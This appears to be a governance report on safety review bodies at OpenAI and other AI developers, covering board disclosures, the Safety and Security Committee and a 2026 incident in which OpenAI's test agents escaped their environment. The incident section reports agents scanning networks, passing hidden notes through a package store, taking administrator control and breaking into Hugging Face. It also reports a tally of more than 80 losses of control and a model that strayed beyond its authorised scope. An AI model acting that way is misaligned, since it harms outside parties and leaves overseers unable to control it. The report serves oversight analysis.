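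Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, learned of the test informally after a board meeting. Altman had not mentioned it. Madhyamam also reported that Microsoft's test had not been disclosed to OpenAI's leadership at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it. Perhaps staff below the leadership gave the advice, or perhaps the leaders knew of a proposal but not that Microsoft had acted on it. If Altman knew of the test, he withheld a bypass from the people who supervised him; otherwise, the information had already failed to reach him, and the board could not have heard it from him.

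Another possible clue was public. On 23 November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) found the complaint three months later, after the new Bing had unsettled journalists with similar replies, and Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new chatbot. Fortune could not authenticate the replies, and the complaint doesn't establish which model produced them. Support staff would have seen an upset customer, but a member of the DSB who knew that GPT-4 was still awaiting approval might have asked which model was running in India.

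Microsoft's explanations changed over time. In February 2023 its spokeswoman Caitlin Roulston told the Verge that the name Sydney belonged to an older chat feature, built on "earlier models" that Microsoft had been trying out in India since late 2020, as Business Today (2023) reported. Her statement may be accurate, but readers could not tell from it whether GPT-4 was among the models Microsoft tested there in 2022. Microsoft later denied that the unapproved test took place. It reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists pressed the company, according to the letter to Altman from the Office of Senator Warren.

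Between those two episodes, Microsoft wrote in its summit paper that the DSB had reviewed several frontier models, "including GPT-4". Microsoft may well have been right about that too, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the public release in March 2023. In that case, a docket listing GPT-4 as reviewed would be correct but would not show that some users had the model before the review. Measuring coverage requires comparing the date of each approval with the date the first user gained access.

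The wording in Microsoft's own paper makes it difficult to call the trial in one country an experiment rather than a deployment, because Microsoft had put the model into a product that members of the public used. In August 2024, the lawmakers asked Altman what the DSB's capability threshold was, how the board reached its decisions, and when a product could bypass safety review. They also asked for an account of every past bypass. A company whose board kept a complete docket should have been able to answer these questions easily.

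### How two executives checked what they heard

In the winter of 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's board that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, asked for the approval documents and learned that the committee had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes the episode, summarising an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, who relied on insiders' accounts.

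Altman may have misremembered, or someone may have given him a careless summary. Toner couldn't tell which from his statement alone. By checking the original record, she found out what the DSB had approved without relying on anyone else's account or first having to settle whether anyone had misled her. Few directors do this routinely, because asking a chief executive for proof can look like an accusation.

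Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a similar check in 2026 testimony for Musk's lawsuit. She said she had looked into a claim that a model was exempt from review, and had then sent the model to be reviewed. This is some of the best evidence that the DSB had real standing inside OpenAI, because a senior executive thought its review mattered enough to verify a claimed exemption. But the review also depended on her, since the DSB might never have known there was a model for it to review if she had accepted the claim.

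Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, gave the court a harsher account. According to Piedmont Exedra, he contended that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked an expert on nonprofit governance to assume this was true and give his opinion of it, so the exchange doesn't establish that it happened. If Molo and Murati meant the same model, they disagree on whether the review took place.

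Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Murati also testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to weaken a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. That may be why he sued, but it doesn't show whether Murati's account of the exemption is right.

### What OpenAI's board was not told

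Until November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had one of the strongest formal powers in the industry, because it could dismiss the chief executive. Several former directors have said that it lacked the information to use that power well. In May 2024 Toner gave her account on a podcast, and Fortune (2024) listed her main allegations:

- OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 without warning the board.
- Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in the company.
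- He gave the board "inaccurate information about the formal safety processes" on several occasions.

These allegations involve different kinds of failure. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a free research preview, and its managers may not have thought the board needed to know about the launch. A rule to report important launches would have helped only if someone had predicted that this one would be important. The ownership of the fund is a simpler case, because Altman knew about it and it bore directly on whether he had a conflict of interest.

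The inaccurate information on safety processes did more damage, because the board needed to understand those processes to judge everything else. Directors who believe that a committee has approved a model will spend their time on other questions. A false account of a review is therefore worse than none, because directors who had heard nothing might have asked about it.

Toner also said that Altman could always come up with an "innocuous-sounding explanation" of why something wasn't a big deal or why someone had misread it, according to a second article in Fortune (2024). Such explanations are hard to reject one at a time, and many will be correct. By Toner's account, after years of these explanations, the four directors who fired Altman concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

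McCauley gave a similar account under oath in Musk's lawsuit. She had joined the board in 2018 and thought its structure would help it resist pressure from investors, as long as management kept it informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified. She said senior leaders were also telling the board about a toxic culture in which others copied the dishonesty.

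Both women voted to remove Altman and later had to defend that decision, so their accounts deserve some caution. But they agree on the main problem, and the DSB episodes are specific cases that others can check against documents. The senior leaders' complaints are also evidence that information was reaching the board by a second route, though it arrived late and mostly concerned Altman's conduct. The directors then had to work out for themselves which of his earlier safety statements they could still trust.

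When the board dismissed Altman, it said only that he had not been "consistently candid", without giving examples. Many outsiders concluded that clumsy directors had wronged him. He returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Better records might not have saved their seats, since Altman had the support of staff and investors, but without examples they had very little to persuade anyone with.

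### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August, shows in unusual detail where the warnings stopped. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They had begun leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's research network.

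| Date in 2026 | Who had the information | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team | An agent was using the message board, and there had been forbidden access to the internet | OpenAI's account of May gives no response |
| 27 June | Security staff on call | Agents taking ExploitGym were scanning the research network, and were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move around | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
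| 5–6 July | Incident responders | An intruder had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory | Took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Incident responders | An alert about unusual account activity led back to ExploitGym | Began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert |
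| 20 July | Incident responders and Hugging Face | Credentials in the agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably involved |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, more than six weeks after the internal team's sighting and two weeks after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

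The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* made the stronger claim that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet. One team at OpenAI knew, but in its account of those weeks OpenAI doesn't name the team or mention whom the team told. We therefore can't say how far up the company the knowledge went, which is the most important missing fact in the chronology for anyone interested in oversight.

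#### The decision of 27 June

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert after detecting that something was scanning the research network for open connections. The responders traced the activity to its source and worked out that the agents were taking ExploitGym and had improvised a message board. The staff on call then advised that the run could continue.

At the time, the responders saw agents hacking during a hacking test, inside an environment that OpenAI had designed to contain them. In Vaughan's terms, this was a routine signal. Stopping the run would have wasted time and computing power, and their colleagues might well have asked why security staff had interrupted a security test.

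However, the agents had gone beyond their assigned targets and were using OpenAI's own infrastructure in a way nobody had intended. The responders also lacked some of the facts on 27 June. Agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, but the evidence emerged only on 5 July, after heavy use had taken the system down. A longer investigation on 27 June might have found it eight days earlier.

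It is less certain that stopping that run would have prevented the attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a different flaw, and some had been in training during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. But a decision to stop would probably have forced someone more senior to ask why, which could have led someone to connect the May sighting with the June alert.

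#### When the leaders understood

By 6 July the responders had closed the holes they knew about, and OpenAI had told Artifactory's maker about the flaw in it. Yet OpenAI wrote that the message board and the importance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Staff on call had identified the message board nine days earlier. Either their finding had not reached the leaders of their own area, or those leaders had not taken it in.

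The warning seems to have been lost near the bottom of the chain, long before it could have reached a review committee. In the invented example, a warning has an 80 per cent chance of being passed on at the first handover. The most important fact about this incident may have been lost at that first handover.

A difference in procedure probably contributed. Security teams have a well-known routine for reporting a flaw in someone else's software to its maker, who fixes it, and on 6 July that routine worked promptly. OpenAI had no equally clear routine for agents that had started to cooperate without permission. The company later wrote that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. If a security engineer sees an intruder with a stolen credential, and a researcher who studies whether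 models pursue their developers' intended goals sees agents that have learned to pool their efforts, each can deal with half of the problem and think all of it is solved.

On 20 July, when the responders compared credentials with Hugging Face, the leaders found out what had happened. After that, teams across the company reported regularly to executives. Unlike in June, information moved very quickly from the responders to the top of the company once there was a known victim and a recognised emergency.

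Three of the four ways of losing a warning may have played a part. The evidence was scattered among the staff of a research network. No launch review could bring it together because no launch was due, and the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Summaries may also have turned an account of cooperating agents into an account of a broken software store, though only the internal messages could confirm that. Nothing in the chronology suggests that secrecy rules stopped anyone from speaking. The incident looks like structural secrecy in Vaughan's sense, and it would probably have happened even in a company with no compartments.

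The same gap exists in European law. The Next Web noted that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but the duty begins only once a model is on the market. The prototype was never on the market, so a regulator relying on that duty would have learned of the attack from the news.

### What OpenAI's account leaves open about its review bodies

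OpenAI's report states that the company's "established safety governance processes", in which it includes the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), covered the investigation and the repairs, so review came after the attack. The report's table of key events from 20 April to 20 July mentions neither body. This is only weak evidence that they were uninformed, because the table mostly lists technical actions by agents and responders and might have left out a committee briefing.

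A fair assessment of SAG and the SSC depends on three questions. Did the team that saw the forbidden internet access in May have a duty to tell SAG? Did the staff on call in June know they could take an ambiguous case to SAG? Did SAG or the SSC learn of the takeover of Artifactory before the cyber tests resumed on 7 July? If the answer to all three is no, the two bodies can't fairly be blamed for failing to act, but their coverage of dangerous testing was poor. If SAG did know about the takeover and let the tests resume, it made a bad judgement that better reporting lines would not have prevented.

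The outside review could not settle this. According to Forlini, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, far more than outside researchers usually get. But the review period began after the sighting in May, the decision of 27 June and the repairs of early July, so the reviewers could study how the agents cooperated much better than how the humans had responded to earlier warnings.

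State investigators may get further. By late August, fifteen states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena. The useful documents would be routine ones, such as the on-call responders' notes, their messages describing the problem to their managers, and the SAG and SSC agendas for June and July.

OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* described the same events as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI's own chronology supports Axios' blunter description for 27 June, when staff saw the activity, understood much of it and let it continue.

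OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, which used to focus on coding agents, to training runs and tests of its most capable models. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and if the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also drawing up rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a test.

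According to OpenAI, this monitoring would have caught the activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would not have been enough by itself, since responders in June received an alert and judged the risk acceptable. The expectation that staff pause when in doubt may matter more than the extra monitoring, because the run on 27 June continued by default and the new rule would require a reason to continue.

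The new rules mainly cover the first handovers, from the monitor to the staff on call and from them to other specialists. In describing the alerts, OpenAI says they go to security and research staff and doesn't mention SAG or the SSC. Alerting a board committee immediately would make little sense, but if the staff on call pause a test and restart it the next day, someone still has to decide whether to tell SAG. With no launch coming up, that decision may again fall to the people running the test.

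## Has OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee exercised real oversight?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has probably exercised real oversight of launches. Its chair testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by demanding more data. There is much less evidence that it has overseen training and testing. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test, and it is still unclear whether the committee heard any of the warnings before the attack.

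### From a 90-day review to a power over releases

OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safety practices. That September it became a permanent oversight committee of the board, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee members had already reviewed the o1 model, and they could delay a launch until OpenAI dealt with their concerns.

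OpenAI had granted this power itself and could presumably have withdrawn it. That became harder in October 2025, when the company made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in return for permission to restructure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, went through these commitments one by one in September 2026. Besides the committee's power to require safeguards or halt a release, five provisions matter most for the SSC:

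- The committee oversees safety and security in both the development and the deployment of models.
- It has a contractual right to approve the for-profit company's actions on safety and security.
- Its chair stays off the for-profit board but may observe all of that board's meetings.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' returns.

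The coalition's judgements need some care because they were written by staff of two advocacy groups who consider the restructuring "a major loss for the public". One of them, Nathan Calvin of Encode, had been cautiously optimistic about the SSC a year earlier. But they also rated OpenAI compliant on the power to halt releases. Many of their complaints are about missing information, which OpenAI could answer by publishing it.

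### Members who serve on two boards

The SSC appears to meet the first of the five conditions for oversight, which is having members. Fortune (2025) reported that it still had four members in November 2025, and Paul Christiano joined in September 2026.

Their independence is harder to establish. When the coalition wrote its review, all of the foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the for-profit company's board. Christiano became the second director to serve only on the foundation's board about six weeks before the deadline in the agreements. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by another group of critics, counts two such directors out of 11 and calls that the bare minimum.

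If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all still on the SSC, three of its five members help govern the company whose releases they review. They may have to approve a sales plan in one meeting and delay the product in the next. The agreements require them to set investors' interests aside on safety questions and to attend annual training on their duties to each board. But it is almost impossible to check why a director voted a certain way, and even the director may not be sure.

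D'Angelo also has business ties to OpenAI. Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, is a large OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that he held personal equity in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements. Neither source claims that these interests affected a specific SSC decision.

The overlap's one advantage is that directors who attend the company's board meetings hear about plans early, whereas Tasha McCauley learned of Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India only by chance. But Kolter can already observe those meetings without a vote, and Christiano has a similar non-voting observer seat, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. So OpenAI could keep most of the advantage with fewer shared directors.

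### What the committee gets to hear

Launches seem to reach the SSC before release. In his testimony, Kolter described the committee asking for more data "prior to final review", which means that a final review takes place and that OpenAI doesn't release the model until it is done. His account doesn't cover how many launches, if any, skipped this review.

A launch should first go through the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a staff group that OpenAI created in December 2023 to assess severe risks. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) describes the original arrangement. A Preparedness team tested models, wrote reports, and made recommendations to SAG and the company's leaders, whose decisions the board could veto. In the April 2025 version, the leaders still decide, and the SSC oversees their decisions.

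The SSC therefore relies on SAG's judgement of whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. If SAG is wrong, the SSC may receive a reassuring report on a model that should concern it. The SSC also needs to know when management overrules SAG's correct judgement. It can demand information from the company, but it can't ask about a disagreement it doesn't know exists. There is no public record of how often management has rejected SAG's advice or whether the SSC heard each time, though these would be among the most useful facts about OpenAI's oversight.

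It is more doubtful whether the committee is kept informed about training and testing. Its mandate covers development, so the Hugging Face tests fell within it even though no launch was due. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing the investigation into the attack. This is awkward because a thorough investigation would have to cover whether the SSC itself had heard of the agents' earlier escapes, and what it did if it had. The coalition could not find this out, and asked OpenAI to disclose how the company had kept the committee informed as the incidents came to light.

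In 2024, the SSC also supported expanding "internal information segmentation", one of the improvements that followed its first review. Dividing information into compartments could make it harder to share, but this does no harm if the SSC's members and advisers have access to every compartment. The agreements give the chair a right to observe board meetings, which is much narrower than a right to inspect a secret research project.

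Staff could in principle go straight to the committee. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the SSC and SAG among others, so they regarded the committee as a place to take a serious complaint. However, they wrote after losing their jobs, so their example doesn't show that the channel works for staff who want to keep theirs.

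### Two hundred safety staff, but whose?

About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Kolter's testimony in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit (Lopatto and Field, 2026). They test models, build safeguards, study how to make models follow human values and investigate misuse. The SSC can draw on their work, and few oversight committees have so much in-house expertise available to them.

But these people work for the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the coalition found no public sign that any of them supports the SSC. That month the foundation pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year and said it would recruit an executive director to oversee grantmaking (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the foundation in court as a "grantmaking organization" and the for-profit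 company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is a strange description of a body that can halt a release, though a lawyer had asked him about staff for safety research, so he may not have meant to deny that the foundation also oversees the company.

The SSC's members are part-time directors. If all five gave it half a day a week, their combined time would equal half of one full-time job, to check the work of about 200 people. Before the Challenger accident, NASA headquarters had the equivalent of about a third of one full-time employee working on the shuttle's reliability and quality. The comparison is rough, since NASA had other safety staff and the SSC's members may work much longer hours. But directors who spend half a day a week on oversight can usually read only what the company sends them.

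OpenAI may have lent the SSC analysts under its unpublished agreement to supply the nonprofit with people and resources. Those analysts would help, but like Marshall's safety director, they would depend for their careers on the organisation they were checking. The outside assessors OpenAI began to admit in November 2026 could also help, although researchers told Boise State Public Radio, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the assessors' access was too narrow. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen that access.

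Christiano's appointment adds more to the committee's expertise than to its capacity. He worked on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021 and knows how a model might deceive the people testing it. On joining the committee, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A committee that wanted to avoid trouble would probably not have chosen him. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment was a public relations move, citing its timing amid the uproar over Hugging Face. That may well be part of the explanation, but Christiano can still ask hard questions and now has the standing to do so.

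#### Did OpenAI dissolve its Preparedness team?

SAG's judgements depend on the Preparedness team's tests of what a model can do. *OpenAI Report Card* claims that OpenAI dissolved the team just before the Hugging Face attack.

The claim rests on an article from a website about AI careers, which is weak support for such an important claim. *OpenAI Report Card* is also inconsistent about the larger pattern of dissolved safety teams. It says in one place that OpenAI has dissolved four since the restructuring, and in another that OpenAI dissolved the same four over roughly two years, which would put some of the dissolutions before the restructuring.

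Two facts from earlier in 2026 are firmer, but neither can settle what happened in July. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as Head of Preparedness in February, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, and Kolter listed a preparedness team among the company's safety groups in May. If a company moves a team's members into other departments, it can be true both that the work goes on, as the company says, and that the team is gone, as former members say. For the SSC, the name of the team matters less than whether someone still runs the tests, has the authority to report bad results, and sends them to SAG.

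### The delays that Kolter described

When a reporter asked Kolter in 2025 whether the SSC had ever halted a release, he declined to answer. On the witness stand, however, he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also caused delays many other times by asking for information before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

This is the best evidence that the SSC works. The informal delays may be stronger evidence than the formal ones, because members who ask for missing data have read the papers closely enough to notice what is missing. By Kolter's account, OpenAI held the model back when members asked for such data. Credit Suisse, by contrast, carried on with business even though nobody produced the comparison of Archegos's margin that members of its oversight committee had asked for.

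Kolter had some reason to present the committee favorably, because he was describing his own work at a trial in which Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its mission. But he was under oath, the events he described could be checked against the company's records, and if he had invented them he would probably have claimed more than two.

His testimony still leaves out most of what is needed to judge the delays. He did not publicly identify the models in the passages that the coalition quoted, and his testimony lacked details of when and why the committee acted. A two-day wait for a missing table and a two-month wait for a new safeguard would both count as delays. The two formal requests may also date from before October 2025, in which case they show the SSC using the power OpenAI gave it in 2024, not the stronger rights in the agreements. The word "requested" also leaves some doubt, because a committee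 that can halt a release doesn't have to request a delay, though its request may work as well as an order.

OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the SSC its right of approval, or explained what counts as a safety and security decision. The coalition asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Such a contract would fall within the SSC's power if "safety and security" covers what customers do with a model, but may not if the term covers only the model's technical risks. The coalition also wants OpenAI to confirm that the SSC will keep its rights after the company's planned initial public offering, which could come in 2027 or sooner.

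The committee's hardest known launch decision was about GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the company's first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the release began on 3 September.

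The SSC could have halted the Astra release but let it go ahead. Whether this was good oversight depends on what members asked for first. They may have spent August demanding better safeguards, or they may have read a summary and agreed. Christiano can't have influenced the decision as a member, because he joined six days after the release began.

### Who ordered the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI held back training or releases at least four times in August and September 2026. If the Safety and Security Committee had ordered even one of these pauses, that would be strong evidence that its power extends beyond launches.

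| When | What OpenAI held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking abilities |
| Announced on 18 August | Two weeks of training for models close to release, and the largest planned training run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra |
| After 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training had got round network controls and reached the internet |
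| Reported on 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

The Preparedness Framework seems to have led to the earliest pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Even the coalition took this as a sign that the framework was still in effect. Under the framework, leadership makes such decisions on SAG's advice.

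In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI presented the August training pauses as its own steps. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the new practices to the press, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The 11-day figure for September comes from OpenAI's November account of its risk management. The Wall Street Journal reported the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters summarised that report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

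None of this shows that the SSC ordered a pause. Management most likely made all four decisions, because the framework gives it that job and the September pause had to begin quickly. SAG probably advised on some of them, and the SSC may have been consulted or may have pressed for them in private. Who decided is least clear for the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the agreements allow the SSC to halt a planned release.

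The pauses are still good evidence about OpenAI. They slowed the company while competitors kept working, and the last one delayed a product for a safety reason before any public harm. Managers may also have acted sooner because they expected the SSC to object. But management can end a pause it ordered whenever it chooses, whereas the company would have needed the SSC's agreement to end one the committee had ordered.

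### Rules that lag behind the models

The last condition is that the organisation carries out the review body's decisions. According to Kolter, OpenAI accepted the SSC's delays. It is harder to tell whether the company also makes the lasting changes the committee asks for, and its handling of its own Preparedness Framework is not encouraging.

OpenAI committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, but the version in force in September 2026 was 17 months old. It predates the restructuring, so it doesn't mention that OpenAI now consists of a nonprofit and a for-profit company, and its account of who can stop a launch omits the SSC's power to halt a deployment.

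The gap was most serious at the Critical level. In April 2025 OpenAI committed to safeguards during the development of any Critical model, whether or not it planned to release the model. It had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be and planned to add them before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before OpenAI had done so. The coalition listed the measures that OpenAI then took, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights, and complained that the company was improvising them.

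A committee can hold a company to a standard that the company wrote when no particular product depended on it. The SSC had no such standard for Astra. It had to judge safeguards that OpenAI had designed for this model, in the weeks when OpenAI wanted to release it. The members may have judged the safeguards very well, but they had less to cite if they wanted to refuse the release.

OpenAI recognised the problem in August, when it said it was rewriting the framework. No revised version seems to have appeared by late November.

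The company's second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is newer but weaker, according to the coalition. It doesn't commit OpenAI to stop development at the Critical level, and it makes outside evaluation optional. It also leaves out SAG's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI wrote this policy to comply with a California law, which lets the state fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking the framework it adopted under that law. If the coalition has read the policy correctly, managers who ignored SAG would violate OpenAI's older policy but might not break the law, so SAG's position still depends mostly on the company's willingness to follow the older policy.

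OpenAI has made at least one change that would help any review body enforce a halt. In November it described a "control room" that can cut off further output from models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control room works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't rely on each research team to build its own off switch. The remaining problem is who may give the order. A committee of five part-time directors can't be on call at all hours, but it could set rules for the people who are and require them to report each use.

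### California's lawsuit

In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the for-profit company and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that is supposed to supervise the company's safety decisions, as defendants. The attorney general's office had negotiated the SSC's powers a year earlier.

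Everything in the complaint is an allegation, which the state makes "on information and belief" and would have to prove. Its main claims about oversight are these:

- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight".
- It failed to comply with its own internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.
- It assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.
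- It ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.

"Oversight" in these passages seems to mean mainly the supervision of tests by staff. The state could prove everything in them without showing that the SSC knew about any of it. But that would still mean the company's tests regularly broke its own rules while the committee either didn't notice or failed to stop it.

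The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How alarming this is depends on what OpenAI counted. An agent that briefly reached a blocked website and a group of agents that took over a server might each count as one loss of control. To judge the SSC, we would need to know how many of these events the committee heard about, and how soon. If it heard about all of them, we would also want to know why testing continued.

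The state writes in its complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. This fits poorly with OpenAI's chronology, in which its own responders traced an alert back to the test before they told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had by then announced the break-in publicly, so the two versions are not far apart, but the difference affects how much credit OpenAI's monitoring deserves.

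OpenAI's public response is that it missed some early signals and has since changed how it works. In its November account, the company said that it had rebuilt its research systems, that training environments for its most advanced models would have no live internet connection, and that it now wanted stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training, even if that meant slower releases. These changes are sensible, but they don't answer the state's claim that OpenAI broke policies it already had. If true, that claim would make new policies less reassuring.

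The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation. The state says its subpoenas produced little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, even the official who negotiated the SSC's powers has been unable to find out how the company used them. The agreements require OpenAI's leaders to meet his office regularly, but nothing about those meetings is public. *OpenAI Report Card* says the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI in October, so federal investigators may learn more.

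The state quotes a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" to show how grave the danger is. It attributes the warning to current and former employees, but the words match the statement Christiano published when he joined the SSC. In the same statement, he asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

By that standard, OpenAI could do a good deal for the committee by publishing more. The agreements require the for-profit company to report publicly on its mission at least once a year. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, but no report seems to have come out by late November 2026. As a public benefit corporation, OpenAI must report on the good it does, but Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* pointed out that its board largely decides what to include. The report could therefore describe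 grants and medical research at length and omit the SSC. It would be more useful to publish a single page with the dates and reasons for the two formal delays, the number of safety incidents that reached the committee, and the number of staff who work for it.

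## How do review bodies at other AI developers compare?

Executives at Google and Microsoft have described internal panels refusing or restricting particular products, though the clearest cases date from 2021 or earlier. Anthropic has released a model under stricter safeguards because of its safety policy. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has appointed directors, but there is no public case of the Trust stopping a launch. At Meta, reviewers approved chatbot rules that the company later disowned. xAI's safety framework gives no review body clear power over releases.

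### Anthropic's trustees and their late majority

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a special class of share that gives them power over the company's board. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* in 2023 that it expected them to deal with long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders had good reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, and not to intervene in day-to-day decisions. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so outsiders can judge them mainly by the directors they choose.

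Those directors arrived later than planned. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had advised Anthropic as outside lawyers, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust would elect one director, then two, and then three out of five. The company's charter set the last step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. A critic obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and published this clause in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

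*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quoted a 2024 timetable under which the Trust would choose two of Anthropic's five directors by July of that year and three by November. The Trust appointed its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024. In May 2025 Anthropic's website still listed only four directors. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new trustee that January, the Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, named two directors it had appointed, Kreps and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The third appointment, due by November 2024, was then 14 months late.

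By May 2026 Anthropic had announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and that directors chosen by the Trust now made up a majority. The announcement didn't list those directors, but a majority of the seven-member board meant at least four. Kreps stepped down on 22 May. If the Trust had chosen exactly four of the seven directors, that left it with three of six, one short of a majority.

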